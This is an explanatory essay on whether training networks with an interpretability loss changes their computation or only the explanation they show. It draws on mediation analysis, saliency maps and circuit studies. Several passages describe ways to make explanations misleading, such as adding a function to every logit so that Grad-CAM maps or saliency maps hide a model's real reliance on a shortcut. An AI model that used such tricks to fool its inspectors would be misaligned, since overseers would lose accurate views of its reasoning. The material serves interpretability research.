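# Does training a model to be interpretable change its computation or only the explanation it displays?

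## The question and the concepts it needs

A neural network gets its behaviour from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network gives the right outputs for a set of examples. Ordinary training does not reward numbers that a person can make sense of, so most interpretability research starts with a finished network and tools for inspecting it. Other researchers add a term to the training objective, called a legibility loss, that rewards internals or explanations people can read. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, call these the passive and the active approach. Their active examples include a penalty that favours networks a shallow decision tree can imitate, and another that pushes each filter in an image network towards a single pattern, such as an animal's head.

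An example makes it easier to see what a legibility loss does to a network. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and trained classifiers to identify which of ten kinds of garment was shown. In one version of the data, they also put a coloured square in the upper left corner that indicated the correct class in up to 95% of the images. A network can score well here by using the square and ignoring the garment, and their standard network relied heavily on the square.

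So they added a legibility loss. The explanation was a saliency map, which shows how strongly a tiny change to each pixel would change the network's score for a class. One form of the loss penalised any saliency outside the garment's outline, and another rewarded maps that matched the outline. Averaged across the shortcuts they tried, the share of saliency inside the outline rose by up to 14 percentage points, but accuracy on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the class rose by at most 1.6 points.

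Two hypotheses could explain the better maps. The changed-pathway hypothesis is that the extra term altered the output pathway, the chain of internal steps through which the input causes the output, so that the answer now depends on sleeves and collars. The display hypothesis is that the answer still depends on the square and only the maps look better. The small gain in accuracy is evidence against a complete change of pathway, but the pathway may have partly changed.

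### Function, computation and explanation

It is easy to confuse what a system outputs, how it computes that output, and what people see as the reason for it. A system much simpler than a neural network will illustrate the differences.

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One runs a loop and keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). The other multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result. Both return 5050 when n is 100, and they agree on every other whole number, so they have the same input-output function, meaning the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. But their computations differ. When n is 100, the loop's running total is 1275 after fifty steps, while the formula program's only intermediate value is 10,100. An intervention, which means setting an internal value by hand and observing what changes downstream, distinguishes the two programs.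 Overwriting 1275 with 0 at the fiftieth step makes the loop return 3775, but the formula program has no running total to overwrite.

Each program could also have a line that prints "multiplied n by n + 1, then halved". The printed sentence is an explanation, which here means anything presented as the reason for an output. It is true of the formula program and false of the loop. The added line is a display channel, meaning computation that produces the explanation but has no causal effect on the output, so deleting it wouldn't change either program's answers. A programmer asked to make the loop program match the explanation could rewrite its arithmetic or just add the line. Someone who saw only the answers and the printed sentence couldn't tell which the programmer had done.

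Neural networks can also produce the same outputs with many different settings of their internal numbers. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can therefore yield contradictory explanations for the same input.

### The training objective

Written out, training with a legibility loss means looking for the θ that makes this sum small:

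L(θ) = T(θ) + λR(θ)

Here θ (theta) stands for the network's adjustable numbers. T is the task loss, which is low when the answers are right. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. R is the legibility loss, for instance the amount of saliency outside the garment. The number λ (lambda) sets how much R counts relative to T. At λ = 0 training is ordinary training, and a larger λ allows a greater loss of accuracy in return for a more readable result. Dembinsky and colleagues tried values from 0.05 to 1 and found that small values shifted the maps and larger ones had little further effect. Some systems use several legibility terms, each with its own λ.

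The network itself is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of simple units. A unit takes inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, and computes

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Each unit in a neural network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight w, adds the products and a constant b (the bias), and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the total. The results, called activations, become the inputs to the next layer. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, θ. They are fixed after training, while activations vary with the input. An intervention on a network usually replaces an activation without changing the weights.

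Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeats one small step many times:

θ ← θ − η(∇T(θ) + λ∇R(θ))

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, a list with one slope for each number in θ. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number grew a little. The learning rate η (eta) sets the size of the step, so each update moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the combined loss. If a weight affects only the explanation, its update comes from R alone, while a weight that serves both the answer and the explanation is updated by both parts of the loss. The formula treats equal drops in R the same, whether they come from a new output pathway or from a display channel.

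Even a network trained without a legibility loss can contain activations off the output pathway. A vision transformer splits an image into patches and carries a vector of activations for each patch through its layers. Many such classifiers read the answer from a separate summary vector, so the last layer's patch vectors don't feed into the answer, and *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) points out that they receive no gradient from the training loss. A legibility loss could reshape those patch vectors without directly affecting the answer. It might still affect the answer indirectly, because the last layer applies the same weights to the patch vectors and the summary vector, and changing the weights to reshape the patch vectors can also change the summary vector.

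### Where an explanation stands

Much depends on where the explanation sits relative to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives formulas for written explanations, which also help with other kinds of explanation. Here x is the input, z is the explanation and y is the answer.

An explanation can be a step before the output. The model produces an explanation z from the input x, then produces an output y with probability p(y | x, z). Chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, has this form. Because y can depend on x as well as z, the answer can still draw on the input directly and ignore the explanation. Mediation analysis calls the effect of x on y through z the indirect effect, and the effect that bypasses z the direct effect. A strict concept bottleneck removes the direct route by first scoring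 concepts that people have named, then computing the answer only from those scores.

The explanation can also come from a branch beside the output, where shared layers feed both the answer and the explanation but neither feeds the other. Sun writes joint generation as p(z, y | x), which covers this arrangement but does not specify whether the answer or the explanation influences the other inside the model.

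When the report comes after the output, the model generates the report z from x and the finished output y, so the report cannot affect the answer it describes. Training the model on its reports can still change later answers if the same weights produce both.

Unlike these, the saliency map in the clothing experiment is a measurement that someone makes from outside the network, and its quality depends on the measuring method as well as on the network. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this problem using a function that equals x₁ + x₂ when the sum is below 1, and equals 1 otherwise. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.9 the function is flat, so both slopes are zero and a saliency map would show nothing, yet setting both inputs to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, if a network's response to the coloured square had levelled off, its saliency map would be clean in that corner even though the network still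 depended on the square.

In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish built-in from after-the-fact explanation by causal role. They count a method as built-in if its readable components lie on the computation path, so that modifying them alters the output. This test is useful but lenient. They also accept hybrid designs in which some information bypasses the readable part through a side channel, so the readable part may contribute much of the answer or very little.

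### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations by their plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) wrote that many authors mixed up these existing terms and argued for keeping them apart. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The printed sentence about multiplying and halving is equally plausible in both summing programs but faithful in only one.

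Jacovi and Goldberg use an invented case to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. In it, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the system works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since a person who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and so loses something.

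The definition of faithfulness doesn't specify what a "reasoning process" is, and Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers had relied on assumptions about it. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The summing programs are a counterexample, at least if reasoning means the steps of the computation. Madsen and colleagues use a definition that is easier to check, in which an explanation is faithful if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the output will change under an intervention, provided that training has prepared the network for that kind of intervention. Sun still considers measuring faithfulness an open problem, because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly and each test uses a different proxy for it.

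Faithfulness alone cannot show which of the two hypotheses is right, because it relates one explanation to one network, and the hypotheses concern the difference between a network trained with the legibility loss and one trained without it. A classifier that depends on the coloured square can have a faithful map that highlights the square. If a legibility loss moves the map onto the garment without changing that dependence, the explanation becomes more plausible and less faithful. The computation can also improve while measured faithfulness falls. When Dembinsky and colleagues instead gave the network extra training on cut-out garments, using data whose backgrounds revealed the class, it relied more on the garment, but its maps had worse faithfulness scores under all six explanation methods they tested.

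### Four possible results of training

Developers usually hope for a changed output pathway. Rachidi, Bozorgpanah and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Multiple Myeloma Prognosis with Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership Data*, used the records of 812 patients with a blood cancer to predict five-year survival. They penalised their network for departing from the predictions of a simple model that used only age and the blood enzyme LDH. A standard measure of feature importance ranked another blood protein first without the penalty, but ranked age first and LDH second at every penalty strength they tried. The pathway almost certainly changed at least somewhat, because the penalty acts on the predictions themselves and a network cannot give different predictions by the same steps. The penalty does not address whether the new steps are any easier to follow.

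A new display channel, like a print statement, adds output without changing the underlying computation. In the simplest case, a developer freezes a trained classifier and trains a separate text generator to explain its answers. The classifier cannot change because no one updates it. A display channel is harder to recognise when the classifier and the explanation generator share weights. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) compares many legibility losses and reports similar accuracy for most of them but pronounced differences in the quality of the explanations. This pattern would appear if the losses changed only a display channel, but also if they produced networks that compute their answers differently and are equally accurate.

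Training can also produce a mixture. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) examines networks that reach an answer through both readable concepts and an unlabelled side channel. It finds that networks optimised only for accuracy rely heavily on the side channel. In the clothing experiment, the network trained with a combination of losses, including the one using cut-out garments, relied less on the square, and its maps moved towards the garment, but its faithfulness score fell. Dembinsky and colleagues conclude that the explanation had changed more than the behaviour.

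The remaining possibility is that the training has a side effect unrelated to legibility. Almost any term added to the loss can act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting chance patterns in its training data. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) describes networks that construct an explanation along with each prediction. They trained faster than ordinary networks and learned more from small samples. That is a real change, and possibly a change of pathway, but the content of the explanations may have played no part in it. A placebo loss, the same extra term with random or irrelevant targets, could help test whether the content mattered.

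The difference matters mainly to people who act on the explanation, and much less to those who only want correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and assumes the model used that reason. If the reason is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no reason at all. Developers run a similar risk when they train a model against the tool they later use to inspect it. If the training produces only a display channel, a fault will disappear from the tool's output but remain in the model, and editing what the tool displays will not change the model's answers.

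## What mediation analysis can show

A display channel has no causal effect on the output, so we can look for one by measuring how much of the input's influence on the answer passes through the explanation. Statisticians developed mediation analysis for this kind of measurement in medicine and social science. A mediator is an intermediate variable that carries part of an effect.

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug is the treatment, aspirin is the mediator and recovery is the outcome. A manufacturer that could get rid of the headaches would want to know how well the drug would work without the extra aspirin.

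### Four kinds of effect

Let X be the treatment, M the mediator (Pearl writes Z) and Y the outcome. Each effect compares a reference value of the treatment, x*, with a new value, x. Y(x) is the outcome when someone sets X to x and lets the other variables respond. Y(x, m) is the outcome when someone also sets M to m. M(x) is the value M would take on its own if X were set to x, and E is an average over all cases in the study.

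TE = E[Y(x)] − E[Y(x*)]

The total effect is the change in the outcome when the treatment changes and the mediator responds as it normally would. In the drug example, it is the difference the drug makes to recovery when patients take as much aspirin as they like.

CDE(m) = E[Y(x, m)] − E[Y(x*, m)]

The controlled direct effect is how much the treatment changes the outcome when the mediator is fixed at the same value for everybody, such as two aspirins a day. It can depend on the dose.

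NDE = E[Y(x, M(x*))] − E[Y(x*)]

The natural direct effect is the effect of changing the treatment while each case keeps the mediator value it would have had without the change. Each patient gets the drug but takes as much aspirin as before. Pearl points out that an American court used much the same test for job discrimination, asking whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

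NIE = E[Y(x*, M(x))] − E[Y(x*)]

For the natural indirect effect, the treatment instead stays at its reference value while the mediator takes the value it would have had under the treatment. In the example, patients get no drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. The indirect effect has no controlled version, because holding variables constant cannot shut off a direct path.

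### Three models with the same outputs

These definitions are easiest to understand in models small enough to calculate by hand. Model A takes a number x, computes m = x, displays m as its explanation and returns y = 2m. Model B also computes and displays m = x, but it returns y = 2x without using m. A mixed model computes and displays m = x and returns y = 1.5m + 0.5x. All three models display the same m and return the same y for every input.

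Intervening on m distinguishes the three models. If we set m to 10 while x is 1, Model A returns 20, Model B returns 2 and the mixed model returns 15.5.

Suppose x rises from 1 to 3. The output rises from 2 to 6 in every model, so the total effect is 4. To find the indirect effect, we keep x at 1 and set m to 3, the value it would have if x were 3. Model A then returns 6, an increase of 4. Model B still returns 2. The mixed model returns 1.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 5, an increase of 3. To find the natural direct effect, we set x to 3 and keep m at 1. Model A then returns 2, Model B returns 6 and the mixed model returns 3.

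| Model | Output rule | Total effect | Controlled direct effect | Natural direct effect | Natural indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | y = 2m | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | y = 2x | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Mixed | y = 1.5m + 0.5x | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In Model B, m is a display channel in the strict sense. In the mixed model, three quarters of the input's effect passes through the displayed value. The two kinds of direct effect agree here only because the models are linear, which makes the direct effect the same at any fixed value of m.

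### What studies of people must assume

The indirect effect depends on Y(x*, M(x)), the outcome for an untreated person whose mediator has the value it would have under treatment. Pearl credits the epidemiologists Robins and Greenland with pointing out that measuring such quantities would require testing the same people twice, with and without the treatment. Researchers can rarely do that, so they compare groups and rely on assumptions.

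*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) proves that an assumption called sequential ignorability is enough to identify the average effects. It requires the treatment to be as good as random among people with the same background characteristics, and the mediator to be as good as random among those who also received the same treatment. Every value of the mediator must have some chance of occurring in each treatment group, and the outcome must not depend on how the mediator came to have its value.

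Their main example, an experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, shows how demanding this is. In it, 136 students watched one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The experimenters suspected that the report affected students' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about public order. They could randomise which report students watched, but not how much students cared about public order. If a student's politics influenced both that attitude and their tolerance, the analysis would wrongly attribute an effect of politics to the attitude.

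A better randomised trial of the treatment would not solve this, because randomisation cannot enforce the assumption about the mediator (*Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, 2012). Statistical adjustment has limits too, because the proof by Imai and colleagues does not allow for cases where the treatment changes a variable that then influences both mediator and outcome. Pearl's approach is also open to an objection of principle, since *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes it as a departure from the idea that causal claims should be reducible to experiments someone could perform.

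### What changes inside a network

An experimenter can perform the missing experiment on a neural network. They run the network on x and record m, then run it on x* and overwrite m with the recorded value. The result is Y(x*, M(x)). The network is the same in both runs, so it can serve as its own control. The experimenter chooses the inputs, which satisfies the assumption about the treatment. Overwriting m also disconnects it from whatever normally determines it, so no hidden common cause can distort the result. Researchers who study people have to assume a causal diagram, but for a network the diagram is available. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the network's own graph of computations.

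These analyses require intervening on the model, not just observing it. In Models A and B, m always equals x, which violates the requirement that every mediator value be possible under each treatment, so recording more inputs and outputs would not separate the models. The experimenter also has to overwrite the activations themselves, because deleting a sentence from the screen leaves the activations that produced it unchanged, and later layers might use them.

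Some problems remain even with full access, such as interaction between the direct and indirect paths. Suppose m = x and y = x × m. Raising the input x from 0 to 3 raises the output y from 0 to 9. But setting m to 3 while x stays at 0 leaves y at 0, and so does setting x to 3 while m stays at 0. The direct and indirect effects are both zero although the total effect is 9, because neither path has any effect without the other. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, but a doctor who gave aspirin both with and without the drug would find that the drug worked.

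The choice of baseline matters for the same reason. If the input falls from 3 to 0 instead, setting m alone to 0 takes the output from 9 to 0, and so does setting x alone to 0. Each path now appears to account for the whole effect. Pearl proves that the total effect of a change equals its indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. In linear models, this means the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but with interactions they need not. The difference between baselines can be large in less contrived cases too. In a population that Imai and colleagues simulated, the true indirect effect was 0.675 with the treatment absent and 4.03 with it present.

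Interventions can also put a network into states it never normally enters. The calculation for Model A used x = 1 with m = 3, a pair of values that no input produces. This is harmless in a linear model, but a large network may process such a combination very differently from those that normally occur.

### Mediation in language models

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models, mainly GPT-2, a family of transformer models from 2019. A transformer has a vector of activations for each word, called the residual stream, and its components add their outputs to that vector. Attention heads move information between words, and MLP layers process each word's vector separately.

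Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2 the words "The nurse said that". GPT-2 assigned a probability of 3.1% to "he" as the next word and 22.4% to "she", a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, which is about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man".

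They applied the same method to attention heads, using sentences with ambiguous pronouns. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them. The heads also seemed to act fairly independently, since the sum of their separate indirect effects differed from their joint effect by at most about 11%. Researchers have since used mediation formulas widely to search for circuits, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that several incompatible circuits can pass the same causal tests.

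### Backup components

A program could compute m = x, then return 2m if m equals x and 2x if it does not. On every ordinary input, the answer comes from m. Overwriting m with a different value triggers the other rule, so the output doesn't change. The indirect effect is zero, as in Model B, even though m is a display channel in Model B but not in this program.

Language models contain something similar. McGrath and colleagues gave factual prompts to a model with 7 billion parameters and studied its layers by ablation, which here means disabling a layer by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. For each layer, they compared how much it directly added to the predicted word's score with how far the score fell after ablation. The score should fall by at least the amount the layer added, because later layers also lose an input they may depend on. For most prompts and layers,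 it fell by less. In the examples they examined closely, a later attention layer increased its own contribution and made up part of the loss.

The developers had trained this model without dropout, a technique that disables units at random during training and so might encourage redundancy, so dropout does not explain the compensation. Compensation is usually incomplete, however. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for individual heads in another model, Pythia-1B, and found imperfect compensation in many heads in the later layers.

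*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports ablations of a well-known circuit in the small GPT-2. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three attention heads help copy "Mary" to the output. Before any ablation, the correct name led the wrong one by 2.57 logits, the raw scores that the model converts to probabilities. Ablating the three heads changed the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

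Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the rest of the network is intact. Both can have the same activation, the same slope and the same lack of effect when ablated alone. So they measured each head's effect with and without the main heads, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the main heads were removed. A known backup outranked another head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. That probability fell from 0.94 to 0.40, slightly worse than chance, when they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage.

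A legibility loss could plausibly create this situation. If developers add the loss to a model that already performs well, the model might start computing its answers through the explanation while keeping the old pathway as a backup. Ablating the explanation would then barely affect performance, so the explanation would seem to be only a display even though the computation had changed. One check is to hold the suspected backups at their normal values during the ablation. When Gong and colleagues did this with the name task, the correct name's lead dropped sharply.

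### Dormant pathways

The opposite mistake is to find an effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three internal units. For an input x, the units take the values h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, so the input reaches the output through h₃. Unit h₁ also varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, while h₂ is connected but dormant, because it is always zero.

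Researchers often suspect that a network stores a feature in a combination of units, so they use a subspace patch, which replaces the value of that combination and leaves everything else unchanged. Suppose the input is 1, so the units hold (1, 0, 1), and an experimenter patches the sum of h₁ and h₂ with its value from a run on the input 5. The sum rises from 1 to 5, and the increase is split evenly, giving h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 2. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the experimenter had patched h₃. The patch therefore seems to have found the pathway, even though it changed the output by transferring the variation in h₁ to h₂.

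Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 on the name task, where the model depends partly on which name comes first. They searched automatically for a combination of units that would change the answer when patched. In one MLP layer, patching the combination reduced the correct name's lead by an average of 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part with no connection to the output. Replacing the entire layer's activations increased the lead by 8%. By contrast, patching a combination in the residual stream reduced the lead by 140.7%, enough to reverse the preference, and still reduced it by 127.5% without the part that cannot affect the heads responsible for copying names.

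Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed the search method, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the removal test to h₃, which both groups accept as the real pathway in the three-unit network. The direction for h₃ is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remaining direction preserved only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the correct answer. For example, a patch from the input 5 into the input 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

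They also think the search in GPT-2 failed to find anything, because the patch in the MLP layer changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases. They add that a percentage change in the lead can exaggerate small differences. If a name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, its lead halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often carry the same signal, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself.

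The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues accept that the phenomenon will be common, but consider it ordinary in how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their small example are artificial, since rotating the coordinates would make the suspicious direction the faithful one. The suspicious patch creates a state that no input produces, but that doesn't settle the matter, because patching h₃ does too, giving (1, 0, 5).

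The reply is convincing about the removal test, but the comparison with the whole layer is still evidence against the MLP pathway. Wu and colleagues' own measurements also suggest that the MLP layers carry hardly any information about name order. For a mediator such as a concept score or a passage of reasoning, replacing the entire state is therefore safer than searching for a combination of units that produces the desired effect.

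Even a strong effect may have little to do with what the mediator is supposed to represent. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave language models a hint that named a wrong answer, then tested whether the hint affected the computation behind their later explanations. In the strongest case, intervening on a direction that encoded the hint had a clear effect. But intervening on a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels produced 61 to 76% of that effect.

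### The change in indirect effect

An indirect effect in a single model does not show what the legibility loss did, because the model might have used the same pathway without it. The quantity to measure is the difference between two models:

ΔNIE = NIE(with the legibility loss) − NIE(without it)

Both models need the same starting point and the same amount of training on the same data, and the experimenter needs to measure both with the same inputs, baseline and mediator. Suppose ordinary training produces Model B and training with the legibility loss produces the mixed model. The indirect effect then rises from 0 to 3 out of a total effect of 4, so most of the effect on the output now passes through the explanation. If the legibility loss instead produces Model B with a more readable version of m, the indirect effect stays at 0.

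The total effect can change as well. *What Changed?* (2022) used mediation analysis to compare language models before and after fine-tuning to reduce gender bias. Both the total effect and the indirect effect through the most influential neurons fell. A smaller indirect effect might mean only that the input has less influence overall, so it helps to report the total and direct effects too. Because the baseline models had received no fine-tuning, it is also hard to separate the effect of the debiasing from that of extra training.

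The model trained without the legibility loss also needs a counterpart to the explanation. For a concept bottleneck, that could be the same units trained without any reward for matching the named concepts. For chain of thought, it could be reasoning that the developers did not train for readability. A saliency map has no such counterpart, because it is a measurement from outside the network and so cannot be a mediator. With the clothing classifiers, an experimenter would instead compare how much the coloured square and the garment each affect each model's answer.

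A difference of zero also leaves open whether the rest of the computation changed. If Model B started computing x + x instead of 2x, it would follow different steps, but its four effects would stay the same.

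## Why the same outputs and explanations can come from different computations

Intervening on one variable can show whether it affects the answer, but it rarely shows how the rest of the computation works. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the available evidence. Suppose a system computes y = abx, and every measurement gives y = 6x. Then ab must be 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3, or 12 and one half, and we could not find out which by measuring x and y again. Similarly, an account of a network's computation is identifiable if no other account fits the evidence equally well.

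A developer who trains a model with a legibility loss ends up with accurate answers and a readable explanation. The more computations that could have produced both, the less the developer can infer about which one the model uses. For one common kind of saliency map, an unlimited number of different computations could have produced the same answers and the same map.

### Adding the same function to every logit

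A classifier computes a logit fᵢ(x) for each class i and converts the logits to probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, considered adding the same function g(x) to every logit. Each exponential in the softmax becomes exp(fᵢ + g) = exp(g) × exp(fᵢ). The factor exp(g) appears in the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the probabilities stay the same for every input. But many saliency methods display the gradient of a logit, which changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g. Since g is arbitrary, the saliency map can change arbitrarily.

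One example has two classes and two inputs, with f₁ = 2x₁, f₂ = 0 and g = 3x₂. The following comparison of the two versions uses x₁ = x₂ = 1.

| | Original | With g added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2 and 0 | 5 and 3 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Gradient of the class 1 logit | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |
| Gradient of the class 1 probability | (0.21, 0) | (0.21, 0) |

The input x₂ does not affect the probabilities in either version, but after the shift the logit map gives it more weight than x₁, the input that decides the answer.

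Adding the same function g to both class scores can also hide a real dependence. Suppose x₁ measures the garment in the clothing experiment, x₂ measures the coloured square, and the classifier relies on both, with f₁ = 2x₁ + 3x₂ and f₂ = 0. Adding g = −3x₂ gives f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = −3x₂. The map for class 1 is now (2, 0), which omits the square. But the probabilities depend only on the difference f₁ − f₂, which is still 2x₁ + 3x₂. A legibility loss that penalised the square's weight in the class 1 map could fall to zero this way, and the display hypothesis would then be correct.

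Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified the image classifier VGG19 by summing the activations in the top left position of its last pooling layer, multiplying the sum by 10 and adding the result to every logit. They then used Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from gradients at a late layer, to find a soccer ball, a maze and a dog in different photographs. The heatmaps computed from the logits moved to the upper left corner, while those computed from the probabilities did not move.

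Adding the term required no training, and ordinary training wouldn't remove it. Lerma and Lucas show that the task loss produces no gradient through the term, because the term doesn't affect the probabilities.

### Why ordinary logit maps look sensible

Logit gradients often highlight the object in the picture, which is puzzling if they can be anything. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that they reflect an implicit density model, a model of which images are common in each class. A softmax classifier can be used as such a model if we treat exp(fᵢ(x)), divided by a constant, as the joint probability density of image x and class i. The gradient of fᵢ then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of the class. Adding g changes which images are common under this model without changing the class the network assigns to any image.

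They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A standard 18-layer network reached 78.01% accuracy. A second network, with an extra loss term based on score matching, which pulls the gradients of a density model towards those of the real data, reached 72.20%. A third, with a term meant to make the density model worse, reached 74.87%, and a fourth, with a simple penalty on the size of the gradients, reached 76.60%.

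To judge the maps, they replaced the pixels each map ranked least relevant with the average colour and measured how much accuracy fell. The score-matched and gradient-penalised networks lost the least accuracy, and the one with the deliberately worse density model lost the most. That could be because some networks tolerate missing pixels better, so they also used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace in the standard network's inputs. The standard network lost less accuracy with the maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks than with its own.

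This supports their view that a good-looking map may tell us more about the images than about the classifier. The evidence that density is the reason is weaker, because the gradient penalty has no density target yet improved the maps while lowering accuracy by only 1.4 points. However, it also seemed to improve the density model, since an independent classifier recognised 80% of the images generated from that network, compared with 73% for score matching and 59% for the standard network. The accuracy figures also show that the extra terms changed the networks' predictions, so these networks are not pure cases of changing the explanation while keeping the same classifier.

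### Explanations that the function fixes

The gradient of a probability, unlike the gradient of a logit, depends only on the input-output function. If two networks give the same probabilities for every input, they have the same probability gradients, whatever happens inside them. The same is true of the difference between two logits, and of the drop in probability after someone deletes part of an image. A legibility loss can't improve such an explanation without changing the function, and therefore the computation.

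Other explanations, such as logit gradients, activations and attention weights, can change while the function stays the same. If a unit computes h = wx and the output is vh, doubling w and halving v doubles the activation without affecting the output. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values taken from different words, so if two words both supply the value 4, the head outputs 4 whether it puts 90% of the weight on one word or splits the weight evenly. A legibility loss that rewards weight on one of those words could therefore shift weight there without changing the head's output.

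Training only on explanations that the function fixes also has weaknesses. One is that a tiny change in the function can produce a large change in its slope. For example, Srinivas and Fleuret add ε sin(mx) to a network's loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the value moves by at most 0.001, but the slope can move by 10. Two networks with nearly identical answers can therefore have very different explanation maps, and ripples of this kind around the training images might satisfy a legibility loss.

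The other, more basic weakness is that an explanation that depends only on the function is the same for every computation of that function, so it cannot distinguish the looping program from the formula program. To learn about the steps, people have to look at internal quantities, which training can alter without changing the answers.

### Counting the circuits in a small network

Examining a network's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues studied a network small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. It had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is 1, and outputs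 1 if either is true.

They first looked for circuits, subsets of the network's components that reproduce the behaviour when everything else is removed, and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then tried to read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, requiring that the reading fit the unit's activations and the gates feeding into it. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations.

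Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of units that could stand for each algorithm's intermediate variables. They tested each mapping with interchange interventions, which replace a variable's value with its value from a run on another input. A mapping is perfect if the network and the algorithm always respond to these interventions in the same way. The search found 159 perfect minimal mappings, covering both algorithms.

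As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow these to one. But when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, a decrease that held up to four gates. They had expected this because a network with more to compute should use its units more efficiently.

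The XOR network has one set of weights and goes through one series of activations for each input, so it does not perform 85 different computations. In the experiment, the standard tests accepted many incompatible descriptions of the same network. An analyst who finds a different circuit after training with a legibility loss may therefore have picked one that was also there before training.

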